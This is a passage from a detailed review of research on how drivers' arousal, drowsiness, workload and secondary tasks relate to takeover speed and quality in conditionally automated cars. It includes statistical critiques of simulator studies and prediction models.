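| Eye activity → trust → takeover quality | 0.29 × 0.083 | 0.02 |

Drivers with higher skin conductance trusted the car less, and drivers who trusted it less took over slightly sooner but less smoothly. Drivers with a higher workload took over more slowly.

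These effects are tiny. If takeover times had a standard deviation of 0.8 seconds, as in Goncalves's study of drowsy drivers, a driver whose skin conductance was one standard deviation above average would take over about 13 milliseconds sooner. At 110 km/h, a car covers 40 centimetres in that time. The largest indirect effect, from eye activity, would be about 45 milliseconds. The direct effect of workload would be larger, at about 0.16 seconds, or 5 metres at the same speed.

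The model has no variable for arousal itself, only separate ones for skin conductance, heart rate variability, breathing and eye activity, so it cannot show that arousal has no direct effect. If each of these is a noisy sign of arousal, arousal could have a larger effect than the one estimated for any single measure. The team dropped heart rate because it fitted poorly with the other heart measurements.

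A small direct effect could also have escaped detection. With 812 independent takeovers, the standard error of an arrow's strength would be roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{812}} \approx 0.035$$

so an arrow would need a strength of about 0.07 to be significant. A direct effect as large as the biggest indirect one, 0.056, would go undetected about two times in three.

The model also includes only straight-line relationships, so it could miss a peak at a middle level of arousal. The experiment did not test the extremes of arousal either. Nothing in it was meant to make drivers angry, and few of them can have become very drowsy with a takeover every three minutes and regular breaks.

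### Cause and correlation in the model

Wang and her co-authors chose the direction of each arrow from earlier research, and the data often cannot show whether a direction is right. In their model, skin conductance affects trust, which affects takeover time. Suppose instead that trust affects both of the others, so that drivers who trust the car sweat less and also take longer to respond. In a simple model with only these three quantities, both arrangements imply the same correlation between skin conductance and takeover time:

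$$r_{\text{skin, time}} = r_{\text{skin, trust}} \times r_{\text{trust, time}}$$

Both would therefore fit the data equally well. The second seems more plausible, since sweating is unlikely to make a driver distrust the car. Wang and colleagues suggest that trusting drivers are less stressed, which would make skin conductance a result of trust rather than a cause.

The ratings have a similar problem because drivers gave them after the takeover, as in the Michigan emotion experiment. The team reminded drivers to rate the period before the request, but if slow takeovers still raised the workload ratings, this would appear in the model as workload slowing the takeover. The model's overall fit is also imperfect, since one of the six measures of fit is 0.931, below the minimum acceptable value of 0.95 in the paper's own table.

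The evidence that the tasks affected drivers is stronger, because the researchers decided who did which task and when. Drivers reported more workload on harder tasks, and the tasks almost certainly caused that. But a task might also delay a takeover for other reasons, such as the driver wanting to finish saying a number.

Separating arousal from the other things bodily signals might show requires changing arousal while keeping the task the same. The Michigan experiment came close by using film clips, but its analysis grouped the takeovers by the drivers' own ratings rather than by clip, which lost part of the advantage of having the experimenters choose the clips.

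### Predicting takeovers from bodily signals

A bodily signal can predict takeover performance without affecting it. Antiperspirant on the fingertips, for example, would lower a driver's skin conductance but leave the takeover unchanged. To predict performance, the signal only has to vary with something that affects it, such as how hard the driver is concentrating on another task.

*DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2020) reports the highest accuracy figures, from neural networks trained on data from the ten seconds before each request. The networks were 96% accurate in predicting whether a driver would respond, 93% for takeover time and 83% for takeover quality, each divided into three classes. But they also used data from the car, the type of task and drivers' answers to a survey about stress and workload, so these figures don't show how much the bodily signals contributed.

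Pakdamanian and colleagues report that earlier models were 61% to 79% accurate. The most accurate, by Braunagel's team, used the complexity of the situation, the driver's task and where the driver was looking, but not heart rate or skin conductance. The choice of method can also affect accuracy a great deal. In *EEG-based Prediction of Driver Takeover Performance*, the best of five machine learning methods was 84.2% accurate and the worst 59.4%, although all five used the same kind of brain recordings.

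A car has to work for drivers it has no data on, so a model that predicts takeover performance should be tested on new drivers. If the same driver appears in both the training and test data, the model can score well by picking up that driver's habits. Du, Zhou and colleagues (2020) avoided this in *Predicting Driver Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*. They pooled 828 takeovers by 129 drivers from two simulator experiments, and repeatedly trained a model on about 116 of the drivers and tested it on the other 13. They classed a takeover as bad if the driver crashed or did much worse than average on reaction time, peak acceleration or a safety measure. By this definition, 109 of the 828 takeovers were bad.

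The model was 84.3% accurate when it used data from the three seconds before each request. However, always predicting a good takeover would have been right in 719 of the 828 cases, or 86.8%. Accuracy is a poor measure when bad takeovers are rare, so the team also reported an F1 score of 64.0%. F1 combines precision (the share of a model's predictions of one class that are correct) with recall (the share of cases in that class that the model identifies).

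The team's precision of 64.5% and recall of 63.9% are consistent with its accuracy only if they are averages over the good and bad takeovers. On that reading, the model identified only about 40 of the 109 bad takeovers and gave about 60 false alarms. It did detect a real signal, since always predicting a good takeover would give an F1 score of about 46%.

The team also tested the model with only some of the information. Here "situation" means the traffic, the time budget and whether the driver had to change lanes.

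| Information the model used | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Situation only | 75.8% | 61.1% |
| Bodily signals only, including the eyes | 77.0% | 56.3% |
| Situation and eyes | 81.8% | 61.5% |
| Everything | 84.3% | 64.0% |

Adding heart rate and skin conductance to the situational and eye data raised prediction accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. Short bursts in skin conductance had the highest importance score of any single feature. These scores measure only how much accuracy drops when a feature's values are shuffled, so they don't show whether the bad takeovers followed high or low arousal.

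These results are compatible with those of Wang's team, who suggest that prediction models may really be estimating a driver's psychological state. The studies also differed in that one used a structural equation model to look for steady trends across all takeovers, while the other used a prediction model to pick out the worst ones. The prediction model could use curved relationships and combinations of signals.

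Nearly all of this work took place in simulators. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) covered 143 papers in *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* and concluded that models trained mainly on simulator data have limited ability to generalise to real roads.

### Auditory tasks without a takeover request

Takeovers without a request partly test whether the request makes prior arousal unimportant. *Effects of in-vehicle auditory interactions on takeover performance*, by Hwang, Choi and Kim, studied such takeovers in 50 drivers aged 20 to 67. The drivers monitored a simulated Level 2 car travelling at 50 km/h while they listened to an audiobook, sent texts by voice, played a guessing game or did one of three memory tasks. Then, without any alert, the car ahead braked or a pedestrian stepped into the road, and the driver had about two seconds to avoid a collision.

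With no extra task, drivers reacted after 0.88 seconds on average, and 43 of the 50 took over successfully. While texting by voice, they reacted after 1.02 seconds on average, and 34 succeeded. During the hardest memory task, 36 succeeded, and many drivers said they had neglected that task to watch the road.

The researchers compared these results with bodily signals from the ten seconds before each hazard. Skin conductance had no detectable relationship with reaction time or success. Drivers with more variable pupil size reacted more slowly. Drivers were more likely to succeed if their gaze was more widely spread or their heartbeat was steadier.

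The skin conductance result is weak evidence against the idea that arousal matters when no takeover request comes, because these drivers were watching the road and usually busy with a task, so few were probably close to sleep. Arousal isn't needed to explain the gaze result, since a driver who scans both pavements is more likely to notice a pedestrian stepping out.

Hwang and colleagues reported associations and did not test predictions on new drivers. They chose the ten-second window because it gave the most significant results, which makes chance findings more likely. Their analysis of the signals also left out which task the driver was doing. A demanding task could have made pupil size vary and slowed the reaction, without either affecting the other. The size of the gaze effect is also very uncertain, as the 95% range for its odds ratio runs from about 4 to more than 19,000.

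### Takeovers that cause arousal

The takeover can also cause arousal. Du, Yang and Zhou (2020), in *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving*, recorded 102 drivers in a simulator and analysed 683 takeovers. Drivers reacted after 2.3 seconds on average, but their skin conductance didn't peak until 5 seconds after the request. It rose more when drivers had 4 seconds to act than when they had 7, but this difference also appeared only at the fifth second, when drivers with the shorter warning had already dealt with the hazard or reached it.

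Heart rate was slower to respond and less consistent. It rose by at least 2 beats a minute in 293 of the takeovers, fell by at least 2 in 177 and changed by less than 2 in the rest. Rises were more common in heavy oncoming traffic, but this difference did not appear until 12 seconds after the takeover request. The team had found no effect of traffic on driving performance in this experiment, even though heart rate differed with traffic.

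Even a false alarm can raise arousal. When Deng's team sounded an alert with no hazard ahead, drivers' skin conductance still rose, but more slowly and to a lower peak than when there was a hazard to avoid. So part of the usual rise probably comes from the hazard and the driver's response to it rather than the sound of the alert.

Du, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioral and Physiological Responses to Takeovers in Different Scenarios*, compared takeovers on highways and urban roads. The car issued its takeover request 100 metres before each hazard, which gave drivers 6.39 seconds at the urban speed of 35 mph and 3.73 seconds at the highway speed of 60 mph. Half of the 40 drivers had to change lanes around an obstacle, and the others had to follow a curve. The table gives average skin conductance bursts from the request until the driver switched the automation back on.

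| Takeover | Skin conductance | Reaction time | Peak acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change, highway | 0.43 µS | 1.78 s | 6.56 m/s² |
| Curve, urban road | 0.31 µS | 2.87 s | 3.79 m/s² |
| Lane change, urban road | 0.29 µS | 2.05 s | 3.44 m/s² |
| Curve, highway | 0.21 µS | 3.24 s | 2.70 m/s² |

The most aroused group reacted fastest and the least aroused group slowest. Across the four group averages, the correlation between skin conductance and reaction time is about −0.8. Urgency could explain this whole pattern even if arousal doesn't speed up takeovers, since an obstacle 3.73 seconds away calls for a fast, hard manoeuvre and is also frightening. Highway driving raised skin conductance in lane changes and lowered it on curves, so skin conductance depended on how difficult and urgent the takeover was, rather than on driving speed alone.

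Signals recorded after the takeover request can't show whether an aroused driver takes over better, because much of the bodily response comes after the driver has acted, and a bad takeover can itself raise arousal. A driver who looks up late and narrowly misses a parked police car will have a racing heart because of the near miss. Deng's team found that skin conductance during takeovers correlated with both reaction time and peak acceleration, but the takeover's effect on arousal could explain at least part of both correlations.

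### Differences between drivers

People's bodily signals differ so much that a raw reading is a poor measure of how aroused someone is. In Wang's model, the driver's identity affected skin conductance more than it affected anything else. Deng's team likewise found that heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity covered very different ranges in different people, and that some people's signals hardly changed while others' varied widely.

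As a result, the average effects in Deng's experiment were small even when they were statistically significant. The team measured them with Cliff's delta, which compares readings from two conditions:

$$\delta = P(X > Y) - P(X < Y)$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are readings picked at random, one from each condition. For finger skin conductance after the easier memory task compared with after watching the road, $\delta$ was 0.04. If ties are rare, the reading after the memory task would be higher only 52% of the time. For heart rate after the harder memory task, the figure was about 58%.

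Differences between people can also create a false link between arousal and performance. Suppose people who sweat easily are also younger and quicker. Pooling everyone's data would then link high skin conductance to fast takeovers, even if each person became slower when they sweated more than usual. The number of people in an experiment therefore matters as well as the number of takeovers. In describing their *ViE-Take* dataset, Wang and colleagues mention two other public datasets with heart rate and skin conductance during takeovers, which cover only 28 and 20 people.

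*An analysis of physiological responses* recommends standardising or normalising the data before using it to estimate readiness. One way is to subtract the driver's own average from each reading and divide the result by that driver's own standard deviation. *Classification of Drivers' Workload Using Physiological Signals in Conditional Automation* took each driver's baseline from an initial five minutes in which the driver watched the road while the car drove itself, and knew that no takeover request would come.

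Comparing a reading with a baseline shows only how the driver has changed since the baseline was recorded. If the driver was already anxious then, later readings may look calm even though the driver is still tense.

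## Whether a faster takeover is a better one

Researchers have to decide what counts as a good takeover, however accurately they measure arousal. Most have timed the driver's first response. But in the model that Wang's team fitted to 812 takeovers, time and quality were unrelated. If that is generally true, finding that aroused drivers reach the brake sooner is weak evidence that arousal makes them safer.

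### Why speed matters

With a short time budget, a late response means a crash. A car that brakes from speed $v$ at a constant rate $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop, which it would cover in $v/2a$ seconds at its original speed. With a time budget of $T$, the driver must start braking no later than

$$t_{\text{latest}} = T - \frac{v}{2a}$$

after the request. At 120 km/h, with hard braking at 8 m/s², that is 2.9 seconds into a 5-second budget or 4.9 seconds into a 7-second one. Drivers in the experiment by Gold's team first braked after 2.06 seconds on average when they had 5 seconds, which left less than a second to spare. The 0.62-second delay after 50 minutes of monotony would use up most of that. A driver with a free lane alongside can respond somewhat later, because at high speed it takes less distance to swerve around an obstacle than to stop.

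*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real cars that drifted out of their lane. The takeover request came only about half a second before the car left the lane. The fastest average takeover time for any group in the experiments that Zhang's team reviewed was 0.69 seconds, so even a very alert driver who relied on the request would have been too late.

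### Acting before looking

Drivers can also respond quickly before they have understood the scene. In the simulator experiment in *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers' Takeover*, drivers took over by pressing a key. When the takeover request interrupted another task without notice, between 18% and 26% of them pressed the key before looking back at the road, so for a moment neither they nor the automation was monitoring it. When they had first received a request to monitor the road, fewer than 3% did this, and they generally took over sooner as well. Giving drivers a chance to look first can therefore improve both their speed and their understanding of the scene.

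In Zeeb's 2015 emergency experiment, it is hard to tell whether drivers crashed because they reacted late or because they chose the wrong response. Drivers who had rarely looked up from their task braked after 2.31 seconds on average, compared with 1.63 seconds for those who had looked up often. Nine of the 20 drivers who rarely looked up crashed, compared with five of the 33 who often did. These results seem to favour faster reactions, but only two drivers in the whole experiment hit the broken-down vehicle in their own lane. The others who crashed swerved into traffic in the left lane, which the researchers had filled with a convoy so that braking was the only safe response. However, drivers who noticed the obstacle late may have swerved because they thought they could no longer stop.

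### What shortens the average takeover

The meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues is the broadest evidence on takeover time. It covers 129 studies, with 520 average times from 4,556 participants and an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The team compared conditions within experiments, looked for correlations across experiments, and fitted a statistical model that combined both kinds of information. The table gives the differences from the within-experiment comparisons and the model.

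| Change in conditions | Within experiments | In the model |
|---|---|---|
| More time or less urgency | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Other road users to take into account | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |
| A visual task, with nothing in the hands | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| A request with sound, compared with a visual one only | −1.41 s | −0.51 s |
| A second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s | not included |

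The model's figures are for urgent takeovers, which are already short, and each effect in the model is a percentage change in takeover time. Holding a device, for example, lengthens the takeover by 26%, which adds fewer seconds to a quick takeover than to a slow one. The within-experiment figures for sound and for other road users each come from five or fewer studies.

Urgency has one of the largest effects on takeover time, and this effect has little to do with how capable the driver is. Zhang and colleagues draw on an older distinction between drivers' ability to respond quickly and their motivation to do so. Drivers with plenty of time use some of it to check the mirrors and adjust their seat, so their slower takeover may be the better one. A very short takeover time may only mean that the situation was dangerous. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers with short time budgets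 or heavy mental workload responded quickly but hazardously, with severe braking or steering. They conclude that a low average takeover time need not be a design target.

The meta-analysis does not settle whether arousal matters. The team left out drowsiness and the length of the automated drive because too few papers reported them, although they thought both were likely to affect takeover time. In the closest comparison, drivers whose eyes were closed before the request took 1.19 seconds longer than alert drivers with no other task. But this result also comes from five or fewer studies, and closed eyes do not always mean sleep.

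### The slow tail

Crashes depend more on the slowest responses than on the average. Across 397 conditions in the meta-analysis, the mean and standard deviation of takeover time had a correlation of 0.82, so conditions with slower averages usually had a wider spread. This partly supports using averages. But the conditions ranged from emergency stops to leisurely handovers, and a correlation across such different situations doesn't guarantee that two groups with the same average have the same spread.

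*Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction* provides a real example of how a comparison of averages can miss a very slow takeover. Women took over after 3.82 seconds on average (standard deviation 1.55) and men after 4.10 seconds (standard deviation 2.05), a difference in averages that was not statistically significant. However, the slowest woman took 9.45 seconds and the slowest man 16.30. His takeover alone accounts for roughly a fifth of the variance among the men, so it would be rash to generalise about men from these figures.

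A worked example shows how much the tail can matter. Suppose two groups of drivers both take 2.7 seconds on average to start braking, with a standard deviation of 0.8 seconds in group A and 1.6 seconds in group B. Their times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail on the slow side. With a 7-second time budget at 120 km/h, anyone who starts braking after 4.9 seconds hits the obstacle.

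| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.7 s | 2.7 s |
| Standard deviation | 0.8 s | 1.6 s |
| Median | 2.6 s | 2.3 s |
| Share who brake within 2 seconds | 19% | 39% |
| Share who brake too late | 1.4% | 8.6% |

The typical driver in group B is faster than the typical driver in group A, and twice as many drivers in group B brake within 2 seconds, but group B has six times as many crashes. If every driver in group B were 0.3 seconds faster, the group's average would be better than group A's, but 7.0% of its drivers would still brake too late.

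An ordinary experiment could easily miss this. With 30 drivers in each group, the expected number of late responses is two or three in group B and fewer than one in group A, a difference that could well be due to chance. The data may also omit the slowest cases, because a driver who never responds has no takeover time to average. Zhang's team point out that published means are too low for this reason.

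Emotion and drowsiness may therefore affect safety differently. If excitement makes every wide-awake driver 0.05 seconds faster, it will prevent very few crashes. Drowsiness could leave most drivers' times nearly unchanged but make a few drivers extremely slow, like the one in Kreuzmair's simulator who took so long to get hands on the wheel. Preventing such lapses could avoid more crashes than making all drivers slightly faster.

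### The same hands, a worse line

Zeeb and colleagues tested speed and quality separately in a second experiment, published in 2016. In it, 79 drivers wrote an email, read the news or watched a video while the car drove itself. A control group of 11 had no task. In the main test, the lane markings faded in a bend and the car gave drivers 4 seconds before it switched the automation off. Once manual driving began, a simulated gust of wind pushed the car left for 10 seconds.

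The four groups did not differ significantly in how soon they put their hands on the wheel or began driving manually. But during the gust, drivers who had been reading the news strayed from the centre of the lane by an average of 0.28 metres, and those who had been watching a video by 0.29 metres, compared with 0.20 metres in the control group. News readers also had higher sideways acceleration. A researcher who measured only response times would have missed these differences in vehicle control.

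The evidence that distraction leaves takeover time unchanged is weaker than the evidence on lane keeping. More than a third of the drivers let the 4 seconds run out, so their time to manual driving was the time limit. Among those who acted sooner, video watchers took significantly longer than the control group (3.02 seconds versus 1.86). The finding that distraction didn't slow drivers' hands is more secure. The control group was also very small. The extra 8 or 9 centimetres of lane deviation caused no accident.

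Drivers' ratings of how distracting each task was did not match their performance well. They rated email the most distracting of the three tasks and video the least, but those who had been writing an email did not perform significantly worse than the control group on any measure.

### When the driving settles

Measuring only the first response also misses what happens later in the takeover. Gruden and colleagues tracked driving for 15 seconds after each of 704 takeovers on simulated city streets. The 58 drivers had been playing a number puzzle on a smartphone, and the takeover request came 5 seconds before the automation became unavailable. The researchers divided the drive after each takeover into short windows and treated a measure as stable once its average no longer differed significantly from its average in any later window.

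| Measure | Stable from |
|---|---|
| Braking; share of time looking away from the road | about 2 s after takeover |
| Pupil size | about 6 s |
| Steering | about 8 s |
| Speed | 8 to 10 s |
| Heart rate | about 10 s or later |
| Skin conductance | not stable by the end of the measurements |

A driver's eyes are therefore back on the road long before the steering settles, and the body stays aroused for even longer. Gruden's team suspect that drivers in this state can drive reasonably well but might react worse if something else went wrong, though they did not test that possibility. The data suggest that drivers can drive steadily while aroused, at least when the arousal is a passing reaction to the takeover.

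The exact times are less certain. A difference can stop being significant because the data are sparse, and movement made many of the heart-rate readings unusable. The takeovers also included a lane change at a junction and parking at the end of the route, so the route itself required some of the steering. The averages also hide drivers who recover slowly. Gruden and colleagues describe another experiment in which about a quarter of drivers were out of their lane for more than 10 seconds in every minute, for over five minutes after taking over.

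Drivers rarely have enough time to settle before they reach a hazard. Liang and colleagues subtracted typical takeover times from the time budgets that various researchers had recommended. On average, this left 6 seconds after a takeover time of 2.65 seconds, but steering and speed took 8 to 10 seconds to settle in the simulator. A driver who responds half a second sooner has half a second more to settle, but will usually still have to deal with the hazard before the driving is steady.

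### Who avoids the collision

*Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025) used a difficult takeover to get enough collisions to compare, and nearly half of the 113 drivers failed it. The drivers had spent about six minutes reading a scrolling text while their car followed another vehicle at 110 km/h. Two seconds after the text stopped, the vehicle ahead changed lanes, revealing a stationary car 8 seconds away. Two faster cars were approaching in the left lane, and within 3 seconds the nearer one had entered the driver's blind spot.

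Fifty drivers crashed, mostly into the first of the fast cars. Of the 63 who did not, 41 stopped or slowed considerably and pulled out only after both cars had passed, and 22 merged between them. Drivers who simply steered away from the obstacle as fast as possible were likely to crash. When the researchers asked afterwards which vehicles had been nearby and how fast they were going, the drivers who had avoided a collision answered more accurately.

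Each driver also took nine tests of attention, coordination and mental control. Spatial working memory, the ability to hold locations in mind, was the best predictor of avoiding a collision. The team measured it by having drivers repeat sequences of squares that lit up on a grid. Under the model, a driver one standard deviation above average on this test would have about a 66% chance of avoiding a collision, compared with 56% overall. Drivers with good hand-eye coordination or a high annual mileage were also more likely to avoid one.

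Stronger inhibitory control, the ability to suppress distractions and stop a response, was associated with more collisions. On the same calculation, a driver who was one standard deviation better at stopping a response would have about a 45% chance of success. Schnebelen and colleagues suggest that these drivers ignored the road so effectively while reading that they were slow to attend to it again, or that they kept ignoring their mirrors afterwards, but they had no eye-tracking data to check this.

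These links need to be replicated. The researchers chose the best of 32,767 combinations of predictors, which tends to overstate the chosen model's accuracy. That model classified 70.8% of the drivers correctly, while predicting success for everyone would have been right for 55.8%. When the predictors were tested one at a time, only spatial memory and response stopping differed significantly between drivers who crashed and those who did not, and neither difference would remain significant after correcting for the number of tests.

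The experiment did not measure arousal, but it shows that arousal would prevent this kind of crash only if it improved the driver's knowledge of where the other cars are. An aroused driver who swerves sooner without that knowledge could be worse off.

### What arousal has been shown to affect

*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* reports an experiment that measured several stages of each takeover and asked drivers about their arousal. The 57 drivers did visual memory tasks until the car warned them of a crash 7 seconds ahead. They had to press a button to enable manual control and then change lanes. After each of the 466 takeovers in the analysis, they rated how alert they had been before the warning, how demanding the takeover was, and how well they could handle it. The difference between the last two ratings gave their spare capacity.

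Self-rated arousal was the most important predictor of how soon drivers pressed the button, and more aroused drivers pressed it sooner. For takeover time, however, measured to the first deliberate steering or braking, information on spare capacity reduced the prediction error by 11.8%. Information on awareness of the situation, which included arousal, reduced it by 5.6% and did not reliably improve the prediction once spare capacity was in the model. Spare capacity also predicted takeover quality better overall.

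This fits the idea that arousal speeds up a reflex more than a decision, but does not prove it. Drivers gave the ratings afterwards, so responding quickly may have raised them. The final model of takeover time also did not include arousal, so arousal may still have a small effect on deliberate responses.

The table sorts the main results on arousal by what the researchers measured.

| Outcome | Drowsy or bored, compared with alert | Emotionally aroused, compared with calm |
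|---|---|---|
| First response | Slower after 50 minutes of monotony, an hour of film or sleep; no clear difference after 25 minutes of monotony or in Goncalves's drowsy drivers | No detectable difference in Du's students; slower in angry taxi drivers |
| Control afterwards | Sharper swerves after an hour of film and in Goncalves's drowsy drivers; more errors after medium or deep sleep; no clear difference after 25 minutes of monotony | In Du's students, lower peak acceleration and jerk with pleasant moods, but only a trend for arousal; worse driving in angry taxi drivers |
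| Crashes | Four against two in Jarosch's 50-minute experiment; one each in the 25-minute one | Five in Du's experiment, too few to compare moods |

Goncalves's experiment is the clearest case of speed and quality coming apart. Judged by takeover time alone, the drivers' drowsiness would have seemed harmless.

There is too little evidence on crashes to support any of the three positions. If the true crash rates were the 11% and 6% that Jarosch's team observed after 50 minutes, an experiment would need about 385 drivers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

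## Ways of raising a driver's arousal and what they cost

A task or music during the drive acts on tonic arousal. Keeping drivers awake this way might prevent some of the slowest takeovers, but a game also occupies their eyes and mind, and often their hands. The design of the takeover request acts mainly on the phasic response. A more alarming request does not occupy drivers beforehand, but it may rush them into the wrong manoeuvre.

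### Tasks that keep drivers awake

The best evidence that an engaging task helps comes from the experiment by Jarosch's team, in which drivers braked 0.62 seconds sooner after 50 minutes of quiz questions. A film did not keep the drivers in Bourrelly's study alert for an hour, so the task may need to require effort from the driver.

Drivers may not need constant activity to stay alert. *Boring and Demanding* reports that, in an experiment with partial automation, occasional breaks for a non-driving task slowed the usual decline in vigilance. Those drivers were supposed to be watching the road, though, so Level 3 drivers might respond differently.

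The clearest cost arises when the task is in the driver's hands. Jarosch and colleagues collected several comparisons in their review.

| Task and takeover | What the researchers timed | Hands free | Object in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an article on a tablet, then steering | Reaction | 2.25 s | 2.8 s |
| Reading an article on a tablet, then braking | Reaction | 2.9 s | 3.1 s |
| Texting on a tablet, then an emergency stop | Hands on the wheel | 1.33 s | 1.78 s |
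| Tetris on a mounted screen or a printed magazine, no urgency, real road | Switching off the automation | 3.5 s | 5.0 s |
| No task or a printed magazine, no urgency | Takeover (median) | 4.6 s | 6.1 s |

The first two rows come from an experiment by Zeeb's team and are the fairest test of reading, since only the position of the tablet changed. Holding the tablet delayed steering by 0.55 seconds, nearly as much time as the quiz had saved after 50 minutes. It delayed braking by only 0.2 seconds, probably because a driver can brake with both hands full. A third experiment in the review fits this explanation. Drivers who had to pull their hands out of a bag responded about 0.7 seconds later when they had to change lanes, but not when they only had to stop.

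Putting the device away can take longer than the rest of the takeover. In *Die Übernahmeleistung des Fahrers im hochautomatisierten Fahren*, a doctoral thesis from Würzburg, Befelein (2023) had drivers play Tetris or a children's colouring game on a tablet. The takeover request came six seconds before the car reached its limit in a bend. Drivers first had to pause the game and either lay the tablet on the passenger seat or pack it into a box and put the lid on. Drivers with no task had a hand on the wheel after 1.2 seconds on average. Those who laid the tablet down took 3.4 seconds after Tetris and 4.1 after colouring. Packing it away raised these times to 6.4 and 5.8 seconds, so Tetris players who did this touched the wheel, on average, after the car had reached its limit.

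Real drivers do have to close laptops and put down hot coffee, although nobody would design a car that requires a lid. Drivers said they were much more immersed in Tetris than in colouring, but the game made no overall difference to how soon they took the wheel. Befelein suspects the colouring was too enjoyable to serve as a dull comparison.

### Drivers who do not want to stop

A task that holds a driver's interest for an hour may also be hard to give up. Wandtner (2018), in *Non-driving related tasks in highly automated driving*, paid 20 drivers to copy sentences on a mounted tablet. Drivers earned 10 cents for a short sentence and 30 for a long one, and lost the same amount if they started a sentence but didn't finish it. When they had about ten characters left to type, the car issued a takeover request, 8 seconds before it would have left its lane in a sharp bend.

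Most drivers went on typing. Those with a display that showed upcoming takeovers continued 65% of the sentences they had started, compared with 76% for those without it. Drivers completed nearly half of the sentences. When they had been typing, at least one wheel was out of the lane for 8% of the time until the end of the bend, compared with 0.2% when they had no task.

Almost all of this harm came from typing that continued after the takeover request. The standard deviation of lane position was 0.20 metres without a task, 0.23 when drivers abandoned the sentence they were typing and 0.44 when they kept typing. Drivers chose whether to stop, so those who did may have been more careful people who would have kept their lane better anyway. The road was also empty, and some drivers may have judged that it was safe to finish.

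In Wandtner's next experiment, drivers had to brake within 4 seconds of the request to avoid a broken-down car. Fifteen drivers could choose whether to continue their task. They were most likely to abandon texting on a hand-held tablet, which interferes most with driving. When the task was to repeat sentences they heard, they carried on in two thirds of cases. A spoken task therefore leaves drivers' hands free but gives them less reason to stop doing it.

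Designers can have the car interrupt the driver's task instead of letting the driver decide when to stop. Jarosch and colleagues report that blanking the task's screen at the moment of the takeover request shortened reaction times and made drivers feel safer. This works only if the task runs on a device that the car controls, so it would not work for a printed book. Wandtner cites an experiment in manual driving in which a similar lockout made drivers feel less in control of their own choices.

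Letting drivers choose their task may help too. In another of Zeeb's experiments, people in a critical situation took over after 2.4 seconds when they had chosen their task, and after 3 seconds when they had to do a task of the same type. This difference is about as large as the benefit of the 50-minute quiz. The review doesn't give arousal levels for either group, so choosing the task may have made it easier to put down rather than made drivers more alert.

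All these drawbacks are greater if the car fails without issuing a takeover request. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, found that tasks harm takeovers most when drivers must recognise without a prompt that they need to act. The inspection company Dekra and university researchers tested such failures in an experiment, reported by the trade news site elektroniknet. Depending on the situation, 58% to 89% of drivers with a tablet task failed to take over successfully, compared with 24% to 61% of those without one. A task intended to keep drivers alert for a takeover request can therefore make them less likely to take over successfully when no request comes.

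### Conversation and spoken games

Talking leaves the eyes and hands free, so it should avoid most of these delays. Jarosch and colleagues describe a quiz game with an audio version and a version that needed eyes and hands. In a takeover with little urgency, drivers who had played the second version took 1.3 seconds longer than those who had played the audio version. In another experiment, drivers played a spoken game of twenty questions until they were given 7 seconds to take over in lighter or heavier traffic. Their eye movements showed that the game made them think harder, but it did not significantly change the timing or quality of their takeovers.

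This is encouraging about the possible harm of conversation but is little evidence of a benefit. The spread of a driver's eye movements shows mental effort, and conversation can't reduce drowsiness in a driver who isn't sleepy. The best sign of a benefit comes from an earlier study, in which drivers braked faster after a phone call. To confirm it, researchers would need to let some drivers become drowsy in silence and compare them with drivers who had been talking for the same length of time. Listening and talking still take attention from the road, as the spoken tasks did in Hwang's Level 2 experiment, which had no takeover requests.

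### Music

Music requires even less of the driver, and in manual driving it has sometimes raised arousal and shortened response times. It may have less effect on someone who isn't driving.

*Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* reports NASA-led experiments, one of which included music. Each participant did two simulated drives of about 48 minutes, one by hand and one supervising a self-driving car. Two groups drove without music, while a third group of 20 listened to a playlist of their own choice on both drives. The researchers counted slow rolling eye movements, which are typical of people falling asleep, and gave everyone a five-minute reaction test after each drive.

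Music did not stop people getting sleepy. The listeners averaged 5.8 slow eye movements while supervising, compared with 0.8 while driving by hand. The second group, without music, averaged 6.9 and 0.8. The listeners also rated themselves sleepier after supervising than after driving.

The reaction test looks better for music. In the second group, people were 22 milliseconds slower after supervising than after driving, but the listeners were only 3 milliseconds slower, a difference that was not significant. It would be easy to conclude that music protected their reactions. However, the p-values imply standard errors of about 9 and 6 milliseconds for these two figures, so the standard error of the difference between them is

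$$\sqrt{9^2 + 6^2} \approx 11 \text{ ms}$$

The 19-millisecond advantage for music is less than twice that, so it could be due to chance. Different people took part in each experiment, and the listeners were also faster than the other groups after driving by hand. None of them had to take over from the car.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Takeover Performance Under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks*, measured Level 3 takeovers by 18 drivers who listened to music, watched entertaining videos, or read news and summarised it aloud. Takeovers were generally fastest after music, while the news task produced the strongest signs of stress in heart rhythm. If arousal alone determined takeover speed, takeovers should have been faster after the news task than after music.

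Invalid data reduced the comparison to 12 drivers. The average difference between music and reading was half the standard deviation of that difference across drivers, which gives a t value of only $0.5 \times \sqrt{12} \approx 1.7$ and is not significant. The experiment suggests that music distracts drivers less than reading does, but it can't show that music helps because it had no condition without a task.

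More stimulating music may bring risks. In *Interactive effects of task load and music tempo*, Karageorghis, Kuan and colleagues (2022) tested 46 people who drove a simulator by hand. In demanding city traffic, participants felt more aroused with fast songs (130 to 140 beats a minute) than with slow ones (60 to 70). The riskiest behaviour at a traffic light also occurred with fast music. A conditionally automated car could stop the music at the takeover request, but the driver would still be in the mood the music had produced.

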